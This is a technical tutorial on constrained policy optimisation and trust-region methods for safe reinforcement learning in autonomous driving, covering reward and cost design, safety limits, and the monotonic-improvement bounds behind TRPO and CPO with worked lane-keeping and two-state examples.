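# Constrained policy optimisation with trust regions for safe reinforcement learning in driving

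## Driving as reinforcement learning with a safety limit

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves at a task by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts its behaviour to make higher scores more likely. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025) recounts how the method has produced programs that beat human champions at Go, the strategy game StarCraft II, and car and drone racing, and how researchers now apply it to driving tasks from lane keeping to city navigation. Errors in a board game are harmless, but a car that learns this way can leave the road during training and may still do so afterwards.

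Constrained policy optimisation is reinforcement learning under a safety limit. The designer scores harm separately from good driving and sets the largest acceptable average harm. Training then looks for the best driving within that limit. Each update relies on predictions from data the car gathered before the update, which hold only for small changes in behaviour. The method therefore also keeps each update within a small range around the current behaviour, called the trust region. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduced CPO, the best-known method of this kind.

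### A car that learns to keep its lane

Suppose a program controls only the steering of a car travelling at a steady 50 km/h in a lane 3 metres wide. This set-up follows a simulated lane-keeping task from *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicles through Parallel Constrained Policy Optimization* (Wen, Duan and colleagues, 2020). At each time step, say ten times a second, the program receives the *state*, which consists of the car's distance y from the centre of the lane, in metres, and the angle β between its heading and the direction of the road, in radians. It responds with an *action*, the angle of the front wheels.

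The *policy*, written π, is the rule for choosing an action in each state. It is usually a neural network, and π(a|s) is the probability that it chooses action a in state s. For steering, the network typically outputs the mean and spread of a bell curve, and the program draws an angle from that curve. This randomness lets the car find better angles by trying ones slightly different from its usual choices.

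After each action the car receives a *reward*. In Wen and colleagues' task the reward is

r = −(100/9)y² − β².

The reward per step is 0 when the car is in the centre of the lane and pointing straight ahead, −1 when it is 30 centimetres off centre, and −25 when it is at the edge of the lane.

Designers have considerable freedom in choosing the state, action and reward. In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) taught a real car to follow a lane. The state was a single camera image, the car's speed and its steering angle, and the action was a steering angle and a target speed. The reward was forward speed, and the trip ended when the safety driver took over, so a high total reward meant a long distance without intervention. They noted that this reward might teach the car to avoid difficult manoeuvres, such as a right turn in Britain.

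A *Markov decision process* consists of states, actions, rewards, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, and the probabilities of starting in each state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. This is roughly true for one car on an empty road. It is less reliable in traffic, because other drivers' behaviour may depend on more than the state contains. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua stress this difficulty in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2016).

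The *return* J(π) is the expected sum of rewards under the policy, with later rewards counting for less:

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …].

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95, a reward 14 steps away counts for about half as much as one now, and a reward 90 steps away counts for about 1% as much. A car that stays 30 centimetres off centre forever receives a reward of −1 at each step, so its return is −1/(1 − 0.95) = −20.

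The *value* V(s) is the expected return from state s when the car follows its policy. The *action value* Q(s, a) is the expected return if the car takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. The *advantage* is the difference between them, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). For example, if a car half a metre off centre has an expected return of −30, and −26 if it first makes a gentle correction, the correction has an advantage of +4. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely.

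### Why a fixed crash penalty is hard to set

The obvious way to teach the car not to crash is to subtract a fixed penalty from its reward for each crash, but the right size for that penalty is hard to choose.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculated how large an accident penalty must be, using overtaking as an example. A trip without an accident earns a total reward between −1 and 1, depending on how well the overtaking goes, and a trip with an accident earns −r. Accidents with probability p lower the expected return by pr. When pr is negligible, a reckless policy that overtakes more often can score better than a careful one. To hold the accident probability to p, the designer needs r to be much larger than 1/p. For one accident in a billion trips, the penalty must be well above a billion.

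A penalty that large makes the return very noisy. The variance of the return grows roughly as pr², where p is the probability of an accident on a trip and r is the penalty. With p = 10⁻⁹ and r = 10¹⁰, the variance is about 10¹¹ and the standard deviation about 300,000, while the best and worst overtaking differ by only 2. The program estimates its improvements from sampled trips, and it is unlikely to detect them through that much noise. It also needs a billion trips, on average, to encounter one accident.

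Published crash penalties have mostly been too small. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) used nine reward functions from the research literature to compare a drive that crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. The crash had the higher total reward under seven of the nine.

They then worked out, for each function, the collision rate at which driving scores the same as staying parked. An invented case shows the method. Let a parked car earn 0, a completed trip of 1 km earn 10, and a crash halfway earn −90. Driving breaks even at nine completed trips per crash, or one collision every 9.5 km. To move the break-even point to one collision per million kilometres, the designer would need a penalty of about ten million. None of the nine functions required safer driving than the rough estimate that Knox and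 colleagues made for a drunk American of 16 or 17, and under the strictest one a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often would still have been worth deploying. (One of the nine came from a racing video game, where road standards do not apply.)

Raising the penalty brings a different problem. Early in training the car drives badly, and under a realistic penalty a bad driver does best by not moving, so training can get stuck with a car that stays still. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a fairly good policy, or raising the weight on collisions gradually to its true value as the driving improves. In practice, all eight research teams that described their process to them had adjusted the reward by hand until the car drove acceptably.

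Penalties are hard to set partly because they put harm on the same scale as other goals. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives the example of trading a pedestrian's life against battery efficiency. Few people could say how to weigh one against the other, though many could say how often a crash is tolerable. A penalty does not directly set that limit because, as Geibel and Wysotzki point out in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2011), it leaves the probability of the bad outcome unknown. Penalties are even harder to set when there are several requirements. When Roy, Girgis and colleagues searched over penalty weights in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the share of workable settings shrank with every requirement they added.

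### The constrained Markov decision process

A *constrained Markov decision process* lets the designer state the tolerable level of harm directly. At each step the car receives a reward and also a *cost*, a separate number that scores harm such as a collision or a lane departure. The cost return J_C(π) is the expected discounted sum of costs, exactly parallel to J(π). The task is then to

maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

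where d is the limit. In the general form that Achiam and colleagues use, there can be several costs, each with a limit of its own, and a policy is *feasible* if it meets all of them. Costs also have their own values and advantages, and a positive cost advantage marks an action as more harmful than the policy's average in that state.

No amount of reward makes up for exceeding the limit d, but staying far below it earns no extra reward. Where speed and safety conflict, training therefore tends to produce a policy that causes as much harm as the limit allows, so d should be a level of harm that the designer would accept actually occurring.

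A limit also means that the best policy may have to be random. Without a limit, some policy that always takes the same action in the same state is as good as any other, but Roy and colleagues note that this does not hold in general once there is a limit. At a single junction, for example, pulling out promptly might have a cost return of 2 and waiting a cost return of 0, with a limit of 1. Always pulling out breaks the limit and always waiting wastes time, so the best feasible policy pulls out promptly half the time. The effect is usually small. Geibel and Wysotzki report that with one limit, equal discount factors and a fixed starting state, some optimal policy randomises in at most one state, and only between two actions there.

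The standard tool for such problems is the *Lagrange multiplier* λ, a number no smaller than zero that acts as the price of a unit of cost in units of reward. It folds the limit into a single expression:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d).

For any fixed λ, the policy that maximises L also maximises an ordinary return with reward minus λ times cost at every step, as with a fixed penalty. But λ now changes according to the limit d, rising when the cost return is above d and falling when it is below, though never past zero. With λ = 2, a limit of 1, a measured cost return of 1.4 and an adjustment rate of 0.5, the new λ is 2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 2.2. Some methods learn λ in this way alongside the policy, while CPO solves for its multipliers afresh inside each update.

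The limit removes the need to guess weights, but rare crashes remain just as hard to observe. Estimating J_C requires data that include some crashes, and an accident happens on average only once in 1/p trips, whether the method uses a limit or a penalty. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concluded that hard safety rules belong outside the learned policy, in a trajectory planner that does not learn.

### Measuring how far a policy has moved

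A trust region needs a measure of the distance between an old policy π and a new one π′. Two are in common use, and both compare action probabilities in a given state. *Total variation* is half the sum of the absolute differences:

D_TV(π′‖π) = ½ Σ |π′(a|s) − π(a|s)|, summed over actions a.

The *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler) is the average, under the new policy, of the logarithm of the ratio between new and old probabilities:

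D_KL(π′‖π) = Σ π′(a|s) ln[π′(a|s)/π(a|s)], summed over actions a.

Suppose that in some state the old policy holds the wheel straight or corrects to the left with probability 0.5 each, and the new policy holds straight with probability 0.6 and corrects left with probability 0.4. The total variation is ½(0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, meaning that ten percentage points have moved from correcting left to holding straight. The KL divergence is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.5) ≈ 0.0201.

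KL divergence is not symmetric, so swapping the two policies in the same example changes it to 0.0204. It is also infinite if the new policy can take an action to which the old one gave zero probability. This is useful here because the old data contain no evidence about such an action.

Pinsker's inequality, D_TV ≤ √(D_KL/2), connects the two measures. In the example, the right-hand side is 0.1003, just above the true total variation of 0.1. The inequality matters because the theory behind CPO bounds the error of its predictions in terms of total variation, while the algorithm requires the KL divergence, averaged over the states that the current policy visits, to stay below the update size δ.

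If a policy draws steering angles from a normal distribution with fixed standard deviation σ, the KL divergence between the old and new policies is the squared shift of the mean divided by 2σ². If σ is 0.1 radians, about 6 degrees, and δ is 0.001, one update can shift the mean steering angle by about a quarter of a degree in every state. The shift can be larger in some states if it is smaller in others, because δ bounds only the average divergence across states.

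### Choosing a cost and a limit

The simplest cost is an *indicator*, which is 1 when the bad event happens and 0 otherwise. Its main advantage is that the limit is easy to interpret. Roy and colleagues show that the cost return of an indicator equals the probability of the event at a given step, with early steps weighted more heavily, multiplied by the sum of the discount weights. A designer can therefore choose a tolerable rate and compute the limit from it. They observe that when costs are harder to interpret, researchers have had to train a policy without any limit first to see what range the costs fall in.

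*Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) gives the conversion for a trip of N steps:

d = rate × (1 − γᴺ)/(1 − γ).

For long trips, d is close to rate/(1 − γ). If the tolerable rate is one dangerous action in ten steps and γ = 0.99, then d = 0.1/0.01 = 10.

The formula can also be used to calculate how often a given limit allows violations. Wen and colleagues assigned a cost of 100 to leaving the lane, with γ = 0.95 and d = 1. This limit is looser than it sounds, since it allows 1 × 0.05/100 = 0.0005 departures per step, or one every 2,000 steps. At ten steps a second and 50 km/h, that is one every 200 seconds, or every 2.8 km.

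Indicators stay at zero until the harm is done, so a car that follows a lorry at two metres for an hour without crashing has a cost of zero. *Graded* costs respond to danger before a crash. Many use time to collision, which is the gap to another vehicle divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A gap of 20 metres closing at 5 metres per second gives 4 seconds. *CARGO* (2026), a method for cooperating vehicles, adds an indicator for collisions to a graded term for the time to collision with the nearest vehicles in front and behind, each with its own weight. For emergency manoeuvres, *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) uses a continuous cost between 0 and 1 that depends on what could follow from the present state. *Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic* (2025) sums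 costs for collisions, risky behaviour and unexpected decisions, and sets the limit according to a risk level.

Graded costs let the program learn from every trip, which matters a great deal when crashes are rare, but the limit loses its meaning as a crash rate. Choosing the weights in the cost also brings back some of the guesswork that the limit was supposed to remove. Suppose a crash costs 1 and ends the trip, while tailgating costs 0.05 per step. With γ = 0.95, a car that tailgates forever has a cost return of 0.05/(1 − 0.95) = 1, the same as a car that crashes at once. If tailgating cost any more, crashing at once would have the lower cost return. Roy and colleagues warn of the corresponding effect with penalties in the reward, which can teach a program to end the episode as soon as possible. The framework allows separate costs and limits for collisions and tailgating, which would preserve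 the collision limit's meaning as a crash rate.

### What discounting and averaging can hide

The conversion from rate to limit rests on an assumption that *Feasible Actor-Critic* spells out: the bad events occur evenly over time. Consider a car that breaks it. This car never leaves its lane in the first 89 steps and is certain to leave it at step 90. With a cost of 100 per departure and γ = 0.95, its cost return is

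100 × 0.95⁹⁰ ≈ 0.99.

The policy meets the limit of 1, even though, at ten steps a second, it drives off the road nine seconds into every trip. A policy that leaves the lane only at the very start of one trip in a hundred has a cost return of 1, so it also passes, and the constraint barely distinguishes between the two.

If the trip ends at the first departure, the probability of a departure by step t under the limit is at most d/(100γᵗ). For the figures above, this bound is 2.8% at step 20 and 22% at step 60. By step 90 it exceeds 100% and no longer restricts the probability.

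With a discount factor closer to 1, the limit rules out departures further in the future. For the same cost and limit, a departure that is certain to happen satisfies the limit only if it occurs at step 459 (46 seconds) or later when γ is 0.99, and at step 4,603 (nearly eight minutes) or later when γ is 0.999. Several recent driving studies, including *Risk-Aware Decision-Making for Autonomous Overtaking* (2026) and *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), give the cost its own discount factor so that the designer can look further ahead for danger than for progress. However, sums over longer horizons are noisier to estimate, and with unequal factors the reward and cost no longer combine neatly into one penalised reward.

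Geibel and Wysotzki prove that if a crash ends the trip and costs 1, the undiscounted cost return is the probability of a crash. The discounted return is never higher than this probability, and it gives more weight to crashes in the near future. Their suggested compromise, which deserves wider use, is to train with the discounted cost, because learning is more stable, and to keep a second, undiscounted estimate for deciding whether the policy is acceptable.

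Besides discounting, J_C has a second problem, which is that it averages over trips. Suppose one trip in a hundred starts in heavy rain, and the policy leaves the lane at once on all of those trips and on no others. The cost return is 1 and the policy meets the limit, although it fails on every trip that starts in heavy rain. *Feasible Actor-Critic* argues for similar reasons that a meaningful limit should hold from each starting state separately.

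*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven ways of writing a safety constraint. Some limit the probability of ever entering an unsafe state, or require the cost to stay under a threshold at every step with certainty. The limit on an expected sum is among the most popular, which the survey attributes to convenience, since the sum has the same mathematical form as the return and the same tools work on both. A limit on the probability of any unsafe state is hard to handle directly, and most work approximates it. The usual approximation, a limit on the expected number of unsafe steps, errs on the safe side because the probability of entering an unsafe state at least once is never greater than that number. An undiscounted limit of 0.01 therefore also keeps the probability at or below 1%. Limiting the probability to 1% does not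 limit the expected number to 0.01, because an expected number of 1 can mean one unsafe step on every trip or a hundred on one trip in a hundred. Later trust-region methods put limits on the worst trips or on every state instead.

### Safe at the end, or safe throughout

A safety limit can apply only to the final policy or to every policy the car follows during training. Many methods ensure only that the final policy is safe. The algorithm in *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning* (2020), for example, adjusts a Lagrange multiplier during training and ensures safety when it converges, but not while it is learning. Achiam and colleagues aimed for safety throughout training. They designed CPO so that every update to a feasible policy produces another that is feasible or nearly so.

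Researchers can measure safety during training by adding up each episode's *violation*, the amount by which the policy's true cost return exceeds the limit. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (2024) distinguishes a total in which safe episodes cancel out unsafe ones from a stricter total that counts only the excesses. If one episode is 0.5 over the limit and the next is 0.5 under, the first total is 0 and the stricter one is 0.5. The stricter total is clearly the right one for a real car, because driving safely later does not undo earlier danger. However, it does not distinguish one long dangerous stretch from scattered lapses, and *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) proposes a measure that does.

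A training run can include crashes without ever violating the safety limit. If the limit allows a crash on 1% of trips and training takes 20,000 trips, a policy that stays exactly at the limit throughout will crash about 200 times.

If a car learns on a real road, its crashes are real, so safety during training is as important as safety afterwards. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of test environments for constrained learning, reflects the aim that a self-driving car should learn to avoid accidents without having to experience them. Kendall and colleagues trained a real vehicle, a two-seat electric Renault Twizy, on 250 metres of road, but they relied on a safety driver rather than a cost limit. The driver took control whenever the car left its lane and could not recover, then put it back in the centre for the next attempt. They also had to balance the random variation in steering, because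 more variation covered more situations but was harder on the driver. They had already found workable settings in a simulator, so the car needed only a handful of attempts on the road.

A crash in a simulator wastes a little computing time. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call safety concerns there minimal, though they expect the difficulty of simulating human behaviour to push more training into the real world. Wen and colleagues observed in 2020 that most reinforcement learning for driving happened in simulation. For training in simulation, a method that allows crashes early on but produces a safe policy may be the better choice, particularly if it learns faster or achieves a higher final return. Learning from recorded drives, a third option, removes the danger of exploration, but Li and colleagues point out that a policy that departs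 from the recorded behaviour also departs from the situations the recordings cover, where estimates of its performance become unreliable.

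## Why a small enough update cannot make the policy worse

An update that is predicted to raise the return can lower it instead, because the new policy takes the car into situations it seldom or never met under the old one. The monotonic-improvement argument shows how small a change must be to guarantee that the return does not fall. Kakade and Langford (2002) proved this for one special kind of update in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) extended the proof to any change of policy in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* and used it to derive TRPO, the algorithm to which CPO later added cost limits. Achiam and colleagues then tightened the bound.

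### A car with two states

A model with two states is small enough to calculate exactly. In state A the car follows another vehicle at a safe distance, and in state B it follows too closely.

| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | keep distance | 1 | A |
| A | close in | 2 | B |
| B | brake | 0 | A |
| B | stay | −10 | B |

The discount factor is 0.9 and every trip starts in A. The old policy always keeps its distance in A and always brakes in B. Its return is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, which is also the value of A. The value of B is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.

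If the car closes in once and then goes back to the old policy, it earns 2 + 0.9 × 9 = 10.1, so closing in has an advantage of +0.1. Staying too close for one step earns −10 + 0.9 × 9 = −1.9, so it has an advantage of −10.9. The old policy's actions have an advantage of zero.

Now suppose an update moves probability α from the old action to the alternative in both states. With any sensible algorithm, "stay" would become more likely only as a side effect. This can happen because a single neural network produces the probabilities for both states. A change in its weights that makes the car bolder in A can easily make it bolder in B as well.

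### The performance-difference identity

The argument starts from an exact formula for the difference between two policies' returns, which Kakade and Langford proved as a lemma:

J(π′) − J(π) = E[A(s₀, a₀) + γA(s₁, a₁) + γ²A(s₂, a₂) + …].

The new policy π′ drives the trip, but the advantages A are those of the old policy π. The new policy's gain is the sum of these advantages along the trip.

The proof adds up the discounted advantages along a trip. On average, the advantage of an action equals its reward, plus γ times the value of the next state, minus the value of the present state. In the sum, the value of every later state cancels because it appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. This leaves the discounted rewards, whose sum averages J(π′), minus the value of the starting state, which averages J(π).

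We can check this with a policy that always closes in and always brakes. It collects an advantage of 0.1 at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, for a discounted total of 0.1/(1 − 0.81) = 0.53. Its return is 2/(1 − 0.81) = 10.53, which is 0.53 above the old policy's. Closing in therefore raises the return as long as the car keeps braking.

It helps to rewrite the identity as a sum over states. Let ρ(s) be the expected number of visits to state s, with later visits discounted like rewards, and let Ā(s) be the new policy's expected advantage in that state. Then

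J(π′) = J(π) + Σ ρ_π′(s) Ā(s), summed over states s.

In the example, the updated policy is in B with probability α at every step after the start, because it moves to B from A, or remains there, with the same probability α. Its discounted visits are 9α to B and 10 − 9α to A. The expected advantages are 0.1α in A and −10.9α in B, so the new return is

10 + (10 − 9α)(0.1α) − (9α)(10.9α) = 10 + α − 99α².

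If Ā(s) is zero or more in every state, the return cannot fall, however much the policy changes. Classic policy iteration relies on this fact. But Schulman and colleagues point out that with estimates, some states with a negative Ā(s) are practically unavoidable. The change in return then depends on how often the new policy visits those states, which is unknown until the car has driven with it.

### Reusing the old policy's visits

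The surrogate replaces the unknown visits with known ones:

L(π′) = J(π) + Σ ρ_π(s) Ā(s).

L differs from the exact formula only in using the old policy's ρ. A program can estimate L from the old data by weighting each recorded action by π′(a|s)/π(a|s), which corrects for how much more or less often the new policy would choose that action.

In the example, the old policy visits A ten times, after discounting, and never visits B, so the surrogate is 10 + α. This includes the small gain from closing in but leaves out the effect of failing to brake. At α = 1, the surrogate predicts a return of 11, while the true return is −88.

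The surrogate is much more accurate than that for small changes. Its error is the change in visits multiplied by the expected advantages. Both shrink in proportion to α, so the error shrinks as α², while the predicted gain shrinks only as α. At α = 0.05 the predicted gain is 0.05 and the error is 99 × 0.05² ≈ 0.25, so the return falls from 10 to 9.80. At α = 0.005 the predicted gain is 0.005 and the error is about 0.0025, so the return rises to 10.0025. The predicted gain and the error are equal at α = 1/99, or about 0.01.

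A small enough step that raises the surrogate therefore raises the return. To use this, an algorithm must determine, without the exact formula, how small the step has to be.

### Kakade and Langford's bound for mixed policies

The standard approach in 2002 was to estimate the value of each action and switch completely to the policy that looked best. If the value estimates are wrong by up to x, such a switch can lower a state's value by as much as 2γx/(1 − γ), or 18x when γ is 0.9. Kakade and Langford's *conservative policy iteration* moves only part of the way. The new policy is a mixture,

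π_new = (1 − α)π + απ*,

where π* is the policy that looks best. One can picture a biased coin that, at each step, gives control to π* with probability α and otherwise leaves it with the old policy. The update in the two-state example has exactly this form, with a π* that closes in and then stays.

We can use the coin to bound the surrogate's error. Let e be the largest absolute value of the expected advantage of π* in any state (10.9 in the example).

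1. With probability (1 − α)ᵗ, the coin has never chosen π* before step t. The car has then behaved exactly as it would under the old policy, so the surrogate has the right distribution of states.
2. Otherwise the car could be anywhere. The mixture's expected advantage lies between −αe and αe in every state, so the surrogate is wrong by at most 2αe.
3. The error at step t is therefore at most 2αe(1 − (1 − α)ᵗ). With discounting, these errors add up to 2eγα²/[(1 − γ)(1 − γ(1 − α))], which is never more than 2eγα²/(1 − γ)².

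The α² appears because the surrogate already accounts for a single departure from the old policy. It is wrong only when one departure takes the car into an unfamiliar state and a second departure follows there, as when the car gets too close to the one ahead and then fails to brake.

Kakade and Langford also derived a step size that is guaranteed to improve the policy and can be calculated from just the average advantage of π* and the range of possible rewards. In the example, this step size is α ≈ 0.00002. The best value is about 0.005, roughly 240 times larger.

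### TRPO's theorem for any two policies

Neural-network policies are rarely mixtures. Changing the network's weights moves the action probabilities by different amounts in different states, and no coin describes the result. Schulman and colleagues' Theorem 1 covers this case. Let α now be the largest total variation between the two policies in any state, and let ε be the largest advantage of any action in any state, again ignoring its sign. Then

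J(π′) ≥ L(π′) − 4εγα²/(1 − γ)².

Their main proof replaces the coin with shared random numbers. If two policies differ by a total variation of at most α, they can draw their actions from the same random numbers so that the actions match with probability at least 1 − α. Two cars that start together and draw their actions this way stay together until the policies first disagree. This first disagreement replaces the first coin flip that selects π* in the argument.

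The only other change is the limit on the expected advantage. The old policy's expected advantage is always zero, so the new policy's can differ from zero only where the two policies disagree. At each disagreement the two actions' advantages differ by at most 2ε, so the new policy's expected advantage lies within 2αε of zero. Replacing αe with 2αε in the rest of the calculation gives the 4 in the theorem.

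In the example the penalty is 4 × 10.9 × 0.9 × α²/0.01 = 3924α², about 40 times the true error of 99α². A factor of ten arises because the proof assumes that a car never gets back after a departure, whereas this car nearly always brakes and returns to A at the next step. That factor would be justified if B were a ditch from which no car returned. A factor of two arises because the proof also allows for the car losing as much by leaving A as by arriving in B. The remaining factor of two arises because the proof allows the old action an advantage as large as ε, when that advantage is actually zero.

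TRPO measures distance by KL divergence. By Pinsker's inequality, the theorem still holds with the largest KL divergence in place of α². This substitution is useless in the example. The old policy never closes in, so the KL divergence of the new policy from the old is infinite. Schulman and colleagues take the divergence in the opposite direction, which gives −ln(1 − α), or roughly α. A penalty of 3924α outweighs a gain of α at every step size, so an algorithm that used it would never change the policy. Policies that start out random, as learned driving policies normally do, avoid this problem.

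### Maximising a lower bound

The theorem leads directly to an algorithm that cannot make the policy worse. Write M(π′) for the right-hand side of the theorem, the surrogate minus the penalty. M is never above the true return. At the old policy the surrogate equals the true return and the penalty is zero, so there M and J are equal. If π_new is the policy that maximises M, then

J(π_new) ≥ M(π_new) ≥ M(π) = J(π).

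The first step holds because M is a lower bound, the second because π_new does at least as well on M as the old policy, and the last because M equals J at the old policy. Repeating the update produces a sequence of policies whose returns never decrease. Statisticians use the same method, called *minorisation-maximisation*, in many other problems.

For the two-state car, M is 10 + α − 3924α²:

| α | Surrogate | True return | Lower bound M |
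|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10.05 | 9.80 | 0.24 |
| 0.01 | 10.01 | 10.0001 | 9.62 |
| 0.005 | 10.005 | 10.0025 | 9.91 |
| 0.0001 | 10.0001 | 10.000099 | 10.00006 |

M is above 10 only for α below 0.00025, and it peaks near 0.00013. An update of that size improves the policy, but only by about a twentieth as much as the best step would.

The guarantee quickly becomes more conservative as the discount factor rises. The multiplier 4γ/(1 − γ)² is 360 at γ = 0.9, 1,520 at 0.95 and 39,600 at 0.99. Driving needs discount factors close to 1, where the guaranteed steps are too small to be useful.

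### CPO's bound with average divergence

TRPO's theorem depends on the state where the policies differ most, even if the car hardly ever goes there. Achiam and colleagues replaced this maximum with an average over the states that the old policy visits. Their Corollary 1 is

J(π′) − J(π) ≥ [L(π′) − J(π)] − 2γε′/(1 − γ)² × (average total variation),

where ε′ is the largest expected advantage of the new policy in any state, ignoring its sign.

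The new ingredient is a limit on how much the policy update can change the time a car spends in each state. The share of discounted time that shifts between states is at most γ/(1 − γ) times the average total variation between the old and new policies. In each state, the total variation limits how much the distribution over next states can shift, and the factor 1/(1 − γ) accounts for the effects of that shift on later steps. In the example, the limit on the share of time shifted to B is 9α, and the actual share is 0.9α. The whole penalty is 1962α², half of TRPO's.

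Corollary 1 is a special case of Theorem 1, which allows any function of the state in place of the old policy's value function. If that function were the new policy's value function, the penalty would be zero and the bound would be exact. This doesn't help in practice, because calculating it would mean evaluating every candidate policy first, but it shows that the penalty measures how badly the old values fit the new policy. The theorem also gives an upper bound, which CPO applies to the cost return.

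The average total variation can be small even when the policy changes a lot in one state. Suppose an update shifts only 0.005 of the probability in A but changes B completely, so that a car that gets too close always stays there. The old policy never visits B, so the average total variation is 0.005 and the surrogate predicts a return of 10.005, but the true return is 5.31.

Corollary 1 still holds, because ε′ is now 10.9 and the bound allows a return as low as 0.2. But ε′ is a maximum over all states, including those that never appear in the data. *Align and Filter* (2026) gives this as the reason the bound is hard to optimise exactly.

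### What practical algorithms give up

TRPO and CPO follow this theory only loosely. Schulman and colleagues list three departures from it, and each of them affects the guarantee differently.

**A constraint replaces the penalty.** The theoretical penalty makes steps far too small, and Schulman and colleagues found it hard to choose a smaller penalty that worked reliably. TRPO therefore maximises the surrogate alone and requires the KL divergence to stay below the update size δ. This change alone removes the guarantee that every update improves the policy, even with perfect information. In the two-state example, the surrogate always increases with α, so the update goes to the edge of the region the designer allows. The policy improves if the designer allows a total variation of 0.005 but gets worse at 0.05. In *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient*, Wang,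 Zhang and Gao (2025) likewise criticise TRPO in general for taking the largest step allowed when the theory calls for a very small one.

What survives is a limit on the damage. Achiam and colleagues' Proposition 1 states that one trust-region update changes the return by at least

−√(2δ) γε′/(1 − γ)².

The old policy is always in the trust region and has a surrogate gain of zero, so the chosen policy's surrogate gain cannot be negative. Performance can therefore fall by at most the penalty in Corollary 1, with Pinsker's inequality converting total variation into KL divergence.

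This guarantee is weak at realistic settings. Achiam and colleagues used δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.995 in their experiments, which gives a worst-case loss of about 5,600ε′. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, two policies' returns can differ by at most 200, so the guarantee is informative only if ε′ is below about 0.036.

The case for the constraint is mostly experimental. Schulman and colleagues compared TRPO with the natural policy gradient, a closely related older method with a fixed penalty, on simulated robots. With the best step size from the range they tried, the natural policy gradient did well on the two easier tasks but never learned to hop or walk forward. TRPO solved every task with δ = 0.01. They report that TRPO tends to improve steadily despite its approximations.

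**Average KL divergence replaces the maximum.** Limiting the maximum imposes a separate constraint for every state, which is impractical for all but tiny problems. The average is not a valid substitute in TRPO's penalty. In the example where B changes completely, using the average would give a penalty of 0.1 and a "lower bound" of 9.91, far above the true return of 5.31. CPO's bound allows an average, provided that the penalty still includes the maximum in ε′.

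Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the average KL divergence between two policies cannot be used to bound the maximum. In their counterexample, the policies have a KL divergence of 1 in a situation that occurs with probability p and agree everywhere else. As p shrinks, the average goes to zero while the maximum stays at 1. In driving, a rare emergency can be such a situation.

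Schulman and colleagues tested the substitution of average for maximum KL divergence only on balancing a pole on a cart, with a six-parameter policy, because the maximum was intractable on their other tasks. The version with the maximum learned somewhat more slowly but otherwise behaved much the same. This is weak evidence for using the average with a driving policy, whose worst states are rare and dangerous.

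**Estimates replace exact advantages.** Schulman and colleagues left estimation error out of their theory for simplicity. *Density-Guided Bootstrap Boundaries for Latent World-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes it in a version of the performance-difference identity. The guaranteed gain is the average estimated advantage minus twice the largest error in any state, all divided by 1 − γ, so there is no guarantee without a limit on that error. For the policy that always closes in and always brakes, the average advantage is 0.053, so the errors would have to stay below 0.026, about a quarter of one percent of the value of A.

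Kakade and Langford's algorithm allows for estimation error by sampling enough trips to measure the average advantage to a chosen accuracy, and it stops when the estimate is too small to distinguish from zero. Each update then improves the policy with high probability. In the two-state example, the inequality they use would require about 170 million sampled trips to measure the average advantage to within half its size with 95% confidence. The inequality assumes worst-case noise, so fewer trips would probably be enough, but real training runs check each update far less thoroughly than this.

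A smaller mismatch is that the theory discounts later visits to a state, whereas implementations usually weight all visits equally. Döring, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) note this in *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO* and regard it as harmless.

### How much the trust region contributes

Wang and colleagues doubt that trust regions explain the success of the methods that use them. They point out that TRPO implementations in common software libraries also train the value estimates for 5 to 80 steps per update, while the plain policy-gradient method takes one.

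With 50 or more such steps, the plain method matched or beat PPO, TRPO's simpler successor, on five simulated robots. It averaged about 2,600 on the Hopper robot, against 1,970 for PPO, and about 3,460 on the Walker, against 2,530. Standard PPO regularly exceeded its own limit on policy change in these tests, and a variant that stayed within the limit did worse.

These results are good evidence that accurate values matter, as the theory would suggest, since every bound above takes the advantages as given. They are weaker evidence that large policy changes are safe, because the plain method made only one policy step per batch of data and, by Wang and colleagues' measurements, stayed within PPO's limit without any constraint. The experiments also measured only reward, and a small loss of reward during training matters less than a small increase in crashes.

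### Newer guarantees for learned policies and values

Kuba, Schroeder de Witt and Foerster (2022) proved in *Mirror Learning* that monotonic improvement holds for almost any measure of policy change, not just KL divergence, and does not need a large penalty. The measure must never be negative, and it must be zero, with zero slope, at the old policy. The update must also be exact, meaning that it can choose the best action probabilities in each state separately and gives every state some weight in the calculation.

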